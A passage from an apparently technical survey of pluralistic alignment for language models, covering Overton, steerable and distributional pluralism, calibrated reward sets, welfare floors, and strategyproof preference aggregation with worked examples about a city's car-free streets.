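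That promise is of little use for a chatbot. With a single prompt, the center of mass is the policy that gives every possible response with equal probability, and almost all possible responses are gibberish. Any sensible policy would also rank near the top for everyone, so the volumes would barely distinguish one sensible policy from another. So a developer would have to start from a short list of reasonable responses.

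Near-duplicates on that list change the volumes. Suppose two groups have opposite favorites, a and b, and those are the only responses. Maximizing the lower of the two groups' shares then produces each response half the time. Adding a copy of b reduces a's probability to 29 percent, so the developer would have to merge near-duplicates here too.

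## Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Welfare functions and voting rules choose a policy by how much people like its responses. A developer might instead want the model to show that people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways to do this. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the range of reasonable answers, a steerably pluralistic model adopts a perspective on request, and a distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a stated population would.

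Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The possible answers are to expand them broadly (A), expand them with exemptions (B), or keep current access for cars (C). The table gives invented rewards for three groups of residents, assuming that a point of reward means the same in each group.

| Answer | Supporters (55%) | Moderates (25%) | Opponents (20%) | Average reward |
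|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: expand broadly | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.65 |
| B: expand with exemptions | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.05 |
| C: keep current access | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.85 |

The utilitarian rule picks B, while a majority vote picks A, which beats each rival 55 to 45. Under both rules, every user gets the same answer and may never learn that much of the city disagrees with it.

### Overton pluralism and the bounds of the reasonable

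In political science, the Overton window is the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues extend the idea to any question. They call an answer *correct* if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is *reasonable* if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety. The window for a prompt $x$ is

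$$W(x) = \{\,y : y \text{ is a reasonable answer to } x\,\},$$

and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its output covers everything in $W(x)$ and nothing outside it. It can list the answers separately or combine them in one response. In the example, it would explain the cases for A, B and C to everyone who asks.

A developer with personalized reward models can estimate how many people support each answer, but still has to decide how much support an answer needs to be in the Overton window. If it must be the favorite of at least 15 percent of people, all three answers are in. At 25 percent, C drops out, although one resident in five favors it. Counting everyone who finds an answer acceptable would be closer to the definition, but requires a cutoff on the reward scale, whose zero point is arbitrary.

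Rewards also can't measure how strong the evidence for an answer is. Under the definition, an answer is reasonable if it has either evidence or popular support, so a false claim about traffic deaths could qualify if a fifth of the city believed it. The developer would have to exclude that claim separately.

The definition also doesn't specify how much space each answer gets. In a 300-word response, equal shares would give each answer 100 words, while shares proportional to support would give A 165, B 75 and C 60. Equal space can make a lopsided question look evenly balanced, which journalists call false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. This seems better than adjusting the length, since an unpopular argument may take just as many words to explain.

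People may not like the overview. If every group gives it a reward of 1.5, its average is lower than B's 2.05, so training on the average reward would move the model away from the overview. Sorensen and colleagues note that people tend to prefer assertive answers, which could have this effect in practice. A developer who wants Overton pluralism may therefore have to impose it, because adding up people's preferences won't necessarily produce it.

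### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, impose it by rewarding coverage. They start from a dataset of 218,000 social situations, each with several perspectives that a language model wrote and people later reviewed. After removing near-duplicates, they use these perspectives as the reference list. The trained model lists its own perspectives on a situation and then summarizes them for the user. Its reward is

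$$R = \alpha_{\text{cov}}\,\frac{\text{references matched}}{\text{all references}} + \alpha_{\text{uniq}}\,\frac{\text{distinct perspectives listed}}{\text{all perspectives listed}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

Coverage can contribute up to 1.5, uniqueness up to 0.3 and correct formatting up to 0.2. A similarity model matches the listed perspectives to the references, and each perspective can match only one reference. Suppose there are five references and a response lists four perspectives. If three match references and the fourth repeats one of those three, coverage is 0.6 and uniqueness is 0.75.

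The table compares the trained models with models that Fu and colleagues prompted to give several perspectives, and with Modular Pluralism, which combines the outputs of several community-specific models. The first score is the average probability, in percent, that a response entails the reference perspectives, according to a language-inference model. The second score comes from an adjusted version of OP-Bench, a benchmark of Overton coverage by Poole-Dayan and colleagues.

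| Model | Reference perspectives | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training improves both Qwen models on both tests. The trained 3B model beats two larger systems on the first test, GPT-OSS by 37 percent and Modular Pluralism by 19 percent, but loses to both on OP-Bench. Some of its advantage on the first test probably comes from learning what the perspectives in that dataset look like.

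The uniqueness reward prevents padding. Without it, responses kept getting longer during training, and the share of distinct perspectives fell from 98 to 91 percent on prompts with five references. Giving uniqueness the same weight as coverage lowered the coverage score on those prompts from 54.6 to 43.7.

In this method, the reference list determines which views count as reasonable. Every reference counts equally, so covering a view that half the public holds earns no more than covering one that hardly anyone holds. The formula also doesn't penalize adding a view that nobody holds, since this leaves coverage unchanged and, if the view is distinct from the others, can only help the uniqueness score. Developers could use personalized reward models to check whether each listed view has real supporters.

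Other benchmarks rely more on what people say. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which extracts opinions from natural crowd discussions, clusters them and checks which clusters a response expresses. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between coverage and political neutrality. One possible reason is that a cautious answer can seem neutral while leaving most views out.

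### Steerable pluralism and its default

For steerable pluralism, the developer chooses a set of perspectives, which may be cultures, political philosophies or particular values. The model is steerably pluralistic with respect to this set if, for every prompt $x$ and every perspective $a$ in the set, its response when steered toward $a$ is consistent with $a$ or follows from it. In the example, a user who asks the model to prioritize access for people with limited mobility gets B, and one who asks for the opponents' perspective gets C.

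Steerable pluralism is the easiest of the three to build from personalized rewards, because each perspective can have its own reward and policy. But users often don't state a perspective, so the model needs a default, which could be one of the perspectives or an overview of them. The developer therefore still has to choose a combining rule, and that choice affects everyone who doesn't know they can ask for something else.

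Stating a perspective doesn't always settle the answer either. A request for the views of "people in this city" still allows all three answers. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad categories can lead to stereotypes. A reward model fitted to a person's own comparisons should be less prone to stereotyping than a model told to answer like a member of their group.

It is also hard to tell whether a model has adopted a perspective or only copied its usual conclusions. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how language models apply organizations' decision policies. In one domain, models reached similar accuracy despite very different scores for following the intended decision process. A model might answer B because it gives priority to limited mobility or because B looks like a safe compromise. The difference would appear only on a question where those reasons lead to different answers.

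Sorensen and colleagues propose a benchmark that steers the model toward each of several objectives in turn and adds up its scores. If the three groups' rewards are the objectives, perfect steering scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, and a model that always answers B scores 6. The total still depends on the relative scales of the groups' rewards. If opponents' rewards were ten times larger, a model that always answered C would get 31 of 36 points despite ignoring every steering instruction. Reporting a separate score for each perspective would avoid this problem.

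Developers also have to decide which perspectives to refuse. Sorensen and colleagues favor steering models toward many perspectives within an acceptable range, which might exclude hate speech, for example. They note that choosing this range is as subjective as deciding which answers are reasonable.

Steering can also affect people other than the user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that helps doctors take clinical notes. If the doctor steers it toward very short notes, the omissions may harm the patient.

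### Distributional pluralism and endorsement

A model $\pi$ is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population $G$ if it is as likely to give each response as that population is:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x).$$

If every resident would answer with their favorite, the model gives A in 55 percent of conversations, B in 25 percent and C in 20 percent. With personalized rewards, a developer can produce these proportions through random dictatorship, the proportional rule described earlier.

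Proportionality can again miss a good compromise. Moderates' expected reward is only 0.95, compared with 3 if the model always answers B, while supporters gain 0.15.

People may also want a chatbot to give answers they wouldn't give themselves. Someone who opposes car-free streets might say "keep current access" in a survey but prefer a chatbot that explains both sides. Personalized rewards predict which responses people prefer, so sampling responses based on those rewards doesn't necessarily reproduce survey results.

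The KL penalty can change the frequencies too. If the developer trains a policy for each group with $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often, then samples the three policies in proportion to group size, answers A, B and C appear about 41, 38 and 22 percent of the time. With a much weaker penalty, the figures are close to 55, 25 and 20 percent.

Standard reward training tends to move models away from the public's distribution of answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after reward training or other fine-tuning, using survey questions and a personality test. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between a model's answers and people's, which is zero when the distributions are identical. For American answers to the survey questions, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for LLaMA 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. It rose in nearly all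 the comparisons, although the models are now old. Reward training may have this effect because it concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answer, whereas a model trained to predict text learns how often people express each view.

Matching a view's frequency may or may not amount to endorsing it, depending on how people use the model. A researcher testing survey questions wants 20 percent of simulated residents to choose C, and those answers are not endorsements. But a resident who asks for advice sees only one answer. If it is C, the resident will reasonably take it as a recommendation, with no sign that 80 percent of the city prefers something else. On the descriptive reading, a group's high reward for C shows that the group prefers C, not that C is good advice.

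The same problem is more serious when a common view is harmful or false, because the model will express it often. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the distribution to reasonable answers. If the developer excluded C in the example as unreasonable and scaled up the remaining shares, A would appear 69 percent of the time and B 31 percent. The developer must therefore judge which answers are reasonable, as with Overton pluralism.

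### Which population the claim is about

A model can be pluralistic with respect to one population but not another. Suppose half the residents in the example live downtown, where 70 percent favor A, 20 percent B and 10 percent C. The other half live in the suburbs, where the shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent. A model that answers A, B and C at rates of 55, 25 and 20 percent matches the distribution for the whole city but not for downtown or the suburbs. If an answer needs at least 15 percent support to count as reasonable, C is in the Overton window for the suburbs and the city but not for downtown.

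A model that adjusts its answers to each group can be even further off. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose a certain option. A model that reverses these figures gets the overall rate of 50 percent exactly right, but its rate for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to name both the kind of pluralism they are testing and the people whose answers define success. Only 29 of the 70 works in their survey met their criteria for doing both. Four of these tested Overton pluralism, and all four tested coverage for the population as a whole, not for separate countries or demographic groups. A model that covers the main views in a country could still leave out a view that is common among the country's elderly residents, and the tests in these four works wouldn't detect the omission.

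The coverage scores that Fu and colleagues report on their own test measure agreement with a list that a language model wrote and people reviewed, so they can't establish what share of any country's residents would find their view in a response.

### A few rewards that match the public's disagreements

A developer who wants to preserve disagreement without keeping a policy for every person needs a smaller set. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a test for whether a set of reward functions is good enough. Give the reward functions $r_1,\ldots,r_k$ weights $\alpha_1,\ldots,\alpha_k$ that add up to one, and let each vote for the response it scores higher. The share of the vote for $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

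$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\big].$$

If $p^*(x,y_1,y_2)$ is the share of people who prefer $y_1$, the set is *$\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated* when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p^*)^2\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

averaged over prompts and pairs of responses from the original model. In the example, three reward functions with weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 are perfectly calibrated. They give A 55 percent of the vote against B and 55 percent against C, and B 80 percent against C.

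Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of $\lceil 1/(4\varepsilon)\rceil$ reward functions is always enough, however many people and prompts there are. To see why, draw $k$ people at random and give each person's reward function equal weight. For any pair of responses, the vote share is then a poll of $k$ people, whose average squared error is

$$\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{k}\le\frac{1}{4k}.$$

Since this is the average over random draws, at least one set of $k$ people does at least that well. The typical error is at most 10 percentage points with 25 reward functions and at most 5 with 100.

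A developer with accurate personalized reward models can draw a random sample of them. Halpern and colleagues address the harder case where only anonymous vote shares are available. They prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is NP-hard in this case, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. Their practical method fits one reward model to the vote shares, then adds more one at a time, fitting each to the remaining error and then readjusting the weights.

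They trained up to eight reward models on each of four datasets and compared them with the best possible single reward that always votes with the majority. Sets of two to four models had lower error than this single reward on new prompts, and the gains leveled off at around six models. On MultiPref, where about four people judged each pair, the models ranked responses quite differently, with correlations between their rankings ranging from −0.33 to 0.69.

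The single reward was a weak baseline because its vote share is always 0 or 100 percent. On a pair that splits 55 to 45, its squared error is about 0.20, while a pooled Bradley–Terry model that predicts a 63 percent share would have an error below 0.01. The experiment therefore shows that several voting rewards represent disagreement better than one does, but not that they represent it better than predicted probabilities do. The advantage of the set is that the developer can train a separate policy on each reward, and so use distinct viewpoints instead of one averaged score.

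Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee the right number of supporters for each answer. In the example, 55 percent of people rank the answers A, B, C, another 25 percent rank them B, C, A, and 20 percent rank them C, B, A. A different population has exactly the same pairwise results:

| Ranking | Share |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 35% |
| B, A, C | 20% |
| B, C, A | 25% |
| C, A, B | 20% |

A set of rewards based on this second population would be perfectly calibrated for the first. But if the developer sampled from that set, the model would give B most often, at 45 percent, and A only 35 percent. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous comparisons have this limit. Personalized reward models avoid it.

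Halpern and colleagues also prove that removing rewards that disagree unusually often with the population leaves the set fairly well calibrated. This result is of little use when opinion is divided. On MultiPref, even a reward that always matched the majority would disagree with a random annotator about 37 percent of the time. To count as an outlier, a reward has to disagree several times more often than the best one, which is impossible here because even three times 37 percent is over 100 percent. Outliers aren't necessarily bad either, since a reward that opposed a common prejudice could be one.

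A developer can use the same set of policies for all three kinds of pluralism. Combining answers from every policy gives an Overton response, choosing the policy that best fits a user's stated preference gives steerable pluralism, and sampling a policy according to the weights gives distributional pluralism. Calibration doesn't determine which of these the developer should use.

### Offering several responses

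Another option is to show the user several separate responses and let them choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, work out how much this can help. They compare a policy that gives $k$ responses with any rival that gives one. The policy is *$(k,f(k))$-robustly aligned* if, for every prompt and every rival policy,

$$\Pr\big[\text{a random user likes one of the } k \text{ responses at least as much as the rival's}\big]\ge f(k).$$

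*Asymptotic universal alignment* means that $f(k)$ approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The best rate that anyone can guarantee in general is

$$f(k)=\frac{k}{k+1},$$

which is one half for a single response, two thirds for two, and 90 percent for nine.

Nash learning can fail to improve when users are shown more responses. In the example, it always gives A, the majority winner, so the 45 percent of users who would prefer B never get it, no matter how many responses they see.

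Cai and Zheng instead imagine $k+1$ players who each respond to the same user, each trying to give the response the user likes best. They look for a policy that no player could improve on while the others keep using it. If all $k+1$ players use this policy, each has the same chance of winning, which is at most $1/(k+1)$. A rival facing $k$ responses from this policy can't do better, so a user prefers the rival's response to all $k$ at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time.

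When the policy in the example shows two responses, each is A about 44 percent of the time, B 34 percent and C 22 percent. At least 83 percent of users like one of the two at least as much as any given rival. But the developer draws the responses independently, so the user sees the same answer twice 36 percent of the time. Choosing the pair together would raise the 83 percent to 91 percent. Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws because training one model to produce whole sets of responses is difficult and nonstandard. Choosing sets directly would be much easier with a short list of candidates and a personalized reward model for each user.

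The guarantee does not cover small groups, so with nine responses, an answer that is the favorite of 10 percent of users or fewer may never appear. A policy designed for many responses can also do badly when the user sees only one, since meeting the 90 percent guarantee with nine responses guarantees only 10 percent with one. Cai and Zheng also note that there is no general proof that self-play training finds the right policy when $k$ is more than 1.

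The definition also assumes that users find and choose their favorite response. This is realistic with three short slogans but less so with nine long medical answers, where a user may pick the most reassuring one. Cai and Zheng suggest that a provider could use a separate model to predict the user's choice. A personalized reward model could make this prediction, and the user would then see only one answer. This works much like steering, except that the user may not know the system has chosen a perspective for them.

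### When only one action is possible

The three kinds of pluralism suit different situations. An Overton response works well when people disagree about a question and the user wants to make up their own mind. Steering resolves differences in taste or values when the answer affects only the person who asked. Matching a distribution is useful for simulating a survey or for varying suggestions across many users. No single model can do all three at once, since a model that always gives an overview of the possible answers doesn't give each answer separately at the rate that people would.

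None of the three kinds of pluralism removes the need to choose when the model has to act. Suppose the city lets an AI system control the barriers on one street. The system can explain all three views, but the barriers must be either up or down. Steering doesn't help if two residents give opposite instructions, and raising the barriers on 55 randomly chosen days in 100 would probably annoy everyone. The city needs a rule for combining preferences, such as the sum, which picks B in the example.

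Refusals create the same problem in an ordinary chat. Suppose a user asks how to disable the barriers, and most residents want the model to refuse. If the model offers both a refusal and instructions, the user still gets the instructions. If it follows the user's perspective, or samples from a population in which some people would help, it will sometimes provide them too. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues, though they warn that relying too much on refusals makes a system less useful. A refusal goes against what the user wanted, so the developer has to decide when other people's objections are strong enough to justify it.

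## Limits on harm and incentives to misreport

When a city must set its barriers the same way for everybody, some residents lose under any rule. The city can limit how much anyone loses, and it should expect some residents who know the rule to misreport their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, addresses both problems by describing a policy through its effects on people rather than the model's parameters.

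### The impact vector

Consider a model that repeatedly picks one of two candidate responses. As in low-rank reward modeling, each person $n$ has their own weights $\theta_n$ and values a response at a weighted sum of its scores. Here the scores are for features such as how detailed or how warm the response is. For a choice $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the first response's features minus the second's, and let $p_z$ be the probability that the policy picks the first. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to picking by coin flip:

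$$U_n=\mathbb{E}_z\big[(\theta_n\cdot\alpha_z)(p_z-\tfrac12)\big]=\theta_n\cdot\psi,\qquad \psi=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z(p_z-\tfrac12)\big].$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A person's weights are the same in every choice, so they can be factored out of the average. The remaining factor, $\psi$, is the same for everyone and is called the *impact vector*. It measures how much more of each feature the policy delivers than coin flips would. Two policies with the same impact vector give each person the same welfare, even if their parameters are very different.

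Suppose half the choices are between a detailed and a brief answer, and half are between a warm and a cool one. The detailed answer scores 1 on detail and the brief one −1. Likewise, the warm answer scores 1 on warmth and the cool one −1. If the policy picks the detailed answer with probability $p_d$ and the warm one with probability $p_w$, its impact vector is $(p_d-\tfrac12,\;p_w-\tfrac12)$, so the possible impact vectors fill a square.

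Three people use the model. Ann's weights on detail and warmth are (3, 1), Ben's are (1, 2) and Cal's are (−2, 1). The weights add up to (2, 4), so the policy with the highest total welfare always picks the detailed answer and the warm one. Ann's welfare is then 2, Ben's is 1.5 and Cal's is −0.5, so Cal would prefer coin flips.

With more features and choices, the square becomes a many-sided convex shape. Maximizing a weighted sum over it is a linear program, which standard software can solve. Each point inside the shape corresponds to one setting of the model's parameters, apart from changes that don't affect its choices. A developer can therefore choose the effects first and then find the model that produces them.

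### Welfare floors

A *welfare floor* is the minimum welfare that the policy must give each person. The developer maximizes the sum subject to $\theta_n\cdot\psi\ge b_n$ for everyone, where $b_n$ is person $n$'s floor. The table gives the best policy in the example when all three people have the same floor. The policy always picks the warm answer, because everyone likes warmth.

| Floor | Detailed answers | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
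|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 75% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

A floor amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. With a floor of zero, Cal counts twice, so the combined weight on detail is 3 + 1 − 4 = 0. Detailed and brief answers then have the same weighted sum, and the floor determines how many of each the policy gives. Ann and Ben are above their floors and get no extra weight.

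The highest floor that a policy can meet for everyone at once is the max-min value, which is 0.5 here. MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the same minimum, but the floor method also selects the policy with the highest total among those that meet the floor.

A floor of zero avoids part of the comparability problem. If all of Cal's weights were multiplied by ten, the sum would favor brief answers, but the same policies would leave Cal worse off than coin flips. The baseline also affects what counts as harm. A coin flip between two good answers is a much higher standard than one between two bad answers, and neither measures how Cal would do without the model.

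Some people may accept a loss if others gain enough. Wojtowicz and colleagues allow for this with a "public spirit" constraint, which lets a person lose up to a set fraction of the average gain. Under the policy chosen without a floor, Cal loses 0.5 and the average gain is 1, so the constraint permits that policy if the fraction is at least one half.

### How misreporting pays

If there is no floor, Cal can do better by exaggerating. If Cal reports a weight of −5 on detail instead of −2, the total weight on detail becomes −1 and the policy always picks brief answers. Cal's true welfare rises from −0.5 to 1.5, while the total true welfare of all three falls from 3 to 1.

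To exaggerate, Cal only has to pick the brief answer every time, which developers would struggle to notice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest Cal picks the detailed answer about once in 56 comparisons, and someone with the exaggerated weight picks it about once in 22,000.

Floors tempt people in a different way, to seem harder to please than they are. With a floor of zero, Cal could claim not to care about warmth. The policy would then have to cut detailed answers to 50 percent to keep Cal's reported welfare from falling below zero, which would raise Cal's true welfare from zero to 0.5.

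*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example for max-min training. Response a is worth 1/2 to each of two people, and response b is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. The max-min rule picks a. If the first person pretends that a is worth nothing to them, a policy that always gives the same response switches to b, and their true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4. A policy that can randomize gives b four times in seven after the same lie, and the first person's average true reward still rises to about 0.64.

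They also show that one person can, by misreporting, destroy nearly all the welfare that summing honest reports would have produced. In their worst case, everyone except one person values response a, but only slightly. That person would gain very little from response b, but claims to care enormously about a feature that only b has and that nobody actually values. This report outweighs everyone else's combined, so the policy switches to b.

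These results concern what people *could* gain by misreporting. An annotator paid per comparison may have little reason to lie, since the final policy hardly affects them, but an organized group that wants a public chatbot to favor its views has a much stronger reason.

### Strategyproof rules and random dictatorship

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. Equivalently, the others' reports determine a menu of policies each person can obtain, and reporting honestly gets that person their favorite from it. The sum isn't strategyproof because Cal prefers the brief-answer policy to the one an honest report produces, and can get it by misreporting.

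Random dictatorship, which draws a person at random and follows their preferences, passes. Ann and Ben would always pick the detailed answer and Cal the brief one, so with equal chances the detailed answer appears two thirds of the time. Ann's welfare is 1, Ben's is 1.17 and Cal's is 0.17. Depending on what Cal reports, the share of detailed answers can be anywhere from 67 to 100 percent, and Cal gets the lowest share by reporting honestly. Exaggerating doesn't help because it leaves Cal's favorite policy unchanged. The developer has to fix each person's chance of selection in advance and check that nobody has registered more than once.

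Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single setting of the parameters gives everyone exactly the same welfare as the random dictatorship lottery, as long as the lottery's average impact vector is inside the set of possible ones. If the vector is on the edge of that set, a single policy can come as close to that welfare as the developer likes. The example's vector is on the edge, because all three people would always pick the warm answer and a logistic model never reaches a probability of exactly one. A weight of 0.35 on detail and 5 on warmth comes very close, giving detailed answers two thirds of the time and warm ones 99.995 percent of the time.

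Majority voting on each choice is also strategyproof here, because Cal can't get a second vote by exaggerating. The detailed answer wins by two votes to one, which leaves Cal with −0.5, the same as under the sum. So a strategyproof rule doesn't necessarily protect anyone from harm.

Random dictatorship resists exaggeration because, like a vote, it ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose one person in 100 values the first response 1,000 points above the second, and the other 99 each prefer the second by 1 point. Relative to a coin flip, always picking the first gives a total of 450.5 points, while random dictatorship, which picks the second 99 percent of the time, gives about −441. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can't guarantee any positive fraction of the best possible total, and that changing people's chances of selection doesn't fix this.

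The loss also occurs under other rules when the policy chooses among many responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ people, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best total in the worst case. Suppose ten people each have a different favorite, worth 1 to them, and the same second choice, worth 0.99, while everything else is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice gives a total of 9.9, but any one person's favorite, or a lottery among the favorites, gives about 1. A rule that selected good second choices would give people an incentive to misreport theirs.

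The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that if at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rules without randomness are dictatorships. Majority voting in the example is strategyproof without being a dictatorship because each vote has only two options and nobody's preference about detail depends on warmth.

A developer could also test whether people can gain by misreporting, instead of requiring a proof that they can't. An and Du (2026) describe this approach in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* for auctions run by neural networks, where researchers search for the false bid that gains a bidder the most. They warn that the search can miss the best false bids, so a rule may pass the test even though a more determined bidder could still gain by lying.

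### Pooled training as a random labeler

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons has the same impact vector as a developer who draws a labeler at random for each choice and follows their answer. The result assumes that the model picks each response as often as it predicts people would, and that the choices in training are distributed like those in deployment.

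When they report honestly, Ann picks the detailed answer 99.8 percent of the time, Ben 88 percent and Cal 2 percent. The pooled model picks it 63 percent of the time, the same as their average. As people's choices become more consistent, this figure approaches the two thirds that random dictatorship gives.

This result is consistent with the earlier theorem that pooling follows the Borda rule, because both follow from the fitted model matching each response's average win rate. In the example with groups of 55 and 45 people, response B wins 72.5 percent of its match-ups under both the fitted model and a random labeler. This result describes the model's average behavior, while the Borda theorem describes which response gets the highest score. A policy trained for high scores under a weak KL penalty no longer behaves like a random labeler.

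People can still gain by exaggerating under pooling, but they gain less. If Ann always picks the warm answer instead of picking it 88 percent of the time, the model's rate rises from 91 to 95 percent. She can't push it further because she supplies only a third of the labels. Once everyone picks their favorite every time, no one can exaggerate any further, and this kind of pooled training becomes strategyproof. Adding up personalized rewards gives people more power to manipulate the result, as Cal's report showed, unless the developer limits the size of the scores.

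Training a policy to maximize the pooled score creates an incentive for another kind of misreporting. Suppose 36 of the 55 people who rank A, B, C claim to prefer C to B. B's Borda score falls from 0.725 to 0.545, and A, their first choice, wins with 0.55.

### Tests on four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. They estimated each participant's weights and calculated how each rule would affect that participant. The language model data came from 2,387 annotators, and the researchers described the responses with 15 features.

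Some of these annotators did worse under the sum, pooled training and random dictatorship than they would have under coin flips. Floors prevent this by design. Average welfare fell as the researchers raised the floor toward zero, though they show the drop only in graphs and give no figure. The drop came from a few annotators whose floors were binding, and leaving one of them out would have helped everyone else. A developer might be tempted to do that, which would defeat the purpose of the floor.

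The table gives the researchers' figures for how much of the best possible total random dictatorship loses and for the average gap between the majority's share and the minority's. A gap of 60 points means an 80–20 split.

| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average majority gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points |
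| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

Random dictatorship loses more when opinion is more evenly divided, because it follows the minority more often. The extreme case of a few strong preferences against many weak ones didn't arise in these data. Even so, a quarter of the attainable welfare is a lot to give up to prevent misreporting that may not be happening. But when choices were highly consistent, welfare varied less between people under random dictatorship than under the sum or pooled training.

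### What the linear model leaves out

All these results depend on the assumption that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the chosen features. The features can be complicated. If someone likes jokes in casual chats but not in medical advice, the developer can add a feature for jokes in medical advice. But a floor can't protect a preference that no feature captures. If the features describe tone and length but not accuracy, the policy could keep a person above their floor and still tell them the wrong dose of a medicine.

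Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the assumption by adding squared features. This clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation, where accuracy on new choices rose from 87.8 to 89.1 percent. If the model with squared features were correct, using the simpler one would lose about 1 percent of total welfare for kidney allocation and 4 percent for language model responses.

This is reassuring about squared terms, but less so about the features in general. The linear model predicted 74.5 percent of annotators' choices between language model responses, but only 60.1 percent of choices in trolley problems, where guessing would get 50 percent right. The welfare figures for trolley problems are therefore based on very rough estimates of what people want.

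Some of the errors come from participants answering inconsistently, which a strategyproof rule can't prevent because it only removes the incentive to lie. In the kidney study, people changed their answer to a repeated question 6.9 percent of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6 percent of prompts.

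### Taking the median instead of the sum

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that discourages exaggeration without following one random person. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's weights from their comparisons, along with a range of plausible values.
2. For each feature, take the median of people's weights. Repeat this for every combination of plausible values.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable of these medians.

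With accurate estimates, the median weights in the example are 1 for detail and 1 for warmth, so the policy always picks detailed, warm answers. Cal can report −5 or −500 on detail without changing the median.

The method is approximately strategyproof. With high probability, the most that person $i$ can gain by misreporting is a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of people, $n$ the number of comparisons per person and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. $\kappa_i$ is larger when person $i$'s comparisons reveal little about some of the policies that the method might choose. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain.

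The guarantee holds only if the policy can adjust each feature independently, as it can in the square. This independence is how the method avoids the $1/k$ limit. The assumption is doubtful for a language model, since more detailed answers are usually longer.

The welfare cost has two parts. If everyone is honest, the policy falls short of the best average welfare by at most

$$c_1\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+c_2\,C\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

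where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants and $C$ is larger when the comparisons cover the best policy poorly. The first part comes from using the median instead of the average, and the second from errors in the estimated weights. The second part grows with the number of people, so keeping it constant when the number doubles takes four times as many comparisons from *each* person.

The first part is too optimistic because Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the median as close to the average when there are many people, which is reasonable if tastes vary symmetrically but not in general. In the earlier case where 70 percent of users mildly prefer a response and 30 percent strongly dislike it, the median is 1 and the average is −2.3, so the method would pick that response even though it lowers average welfare. Recruiting more people with the same mix of tastes wouldn't change this.

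## Whether the value judgment returns when rewards are combined

If a developer takes the median of people's weights instead of the average, users gain nothing by exaggerating, but 30 percent of them may get a response they strongly dislike. Deciding whether that tradeoff is fair takes a value judgment that can't be derived from reward scores. Personalized reward models were attractive partly because developers can fit them without deciding whose preference should win. Combining the models may require that decision after all, or it may require a different kind of judgment.

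### The argument and its limits

The case for saying that the judgment returns has four steps:

1. A personalized reward model describes what someone prefers. It contains nothing about whose preference should win.
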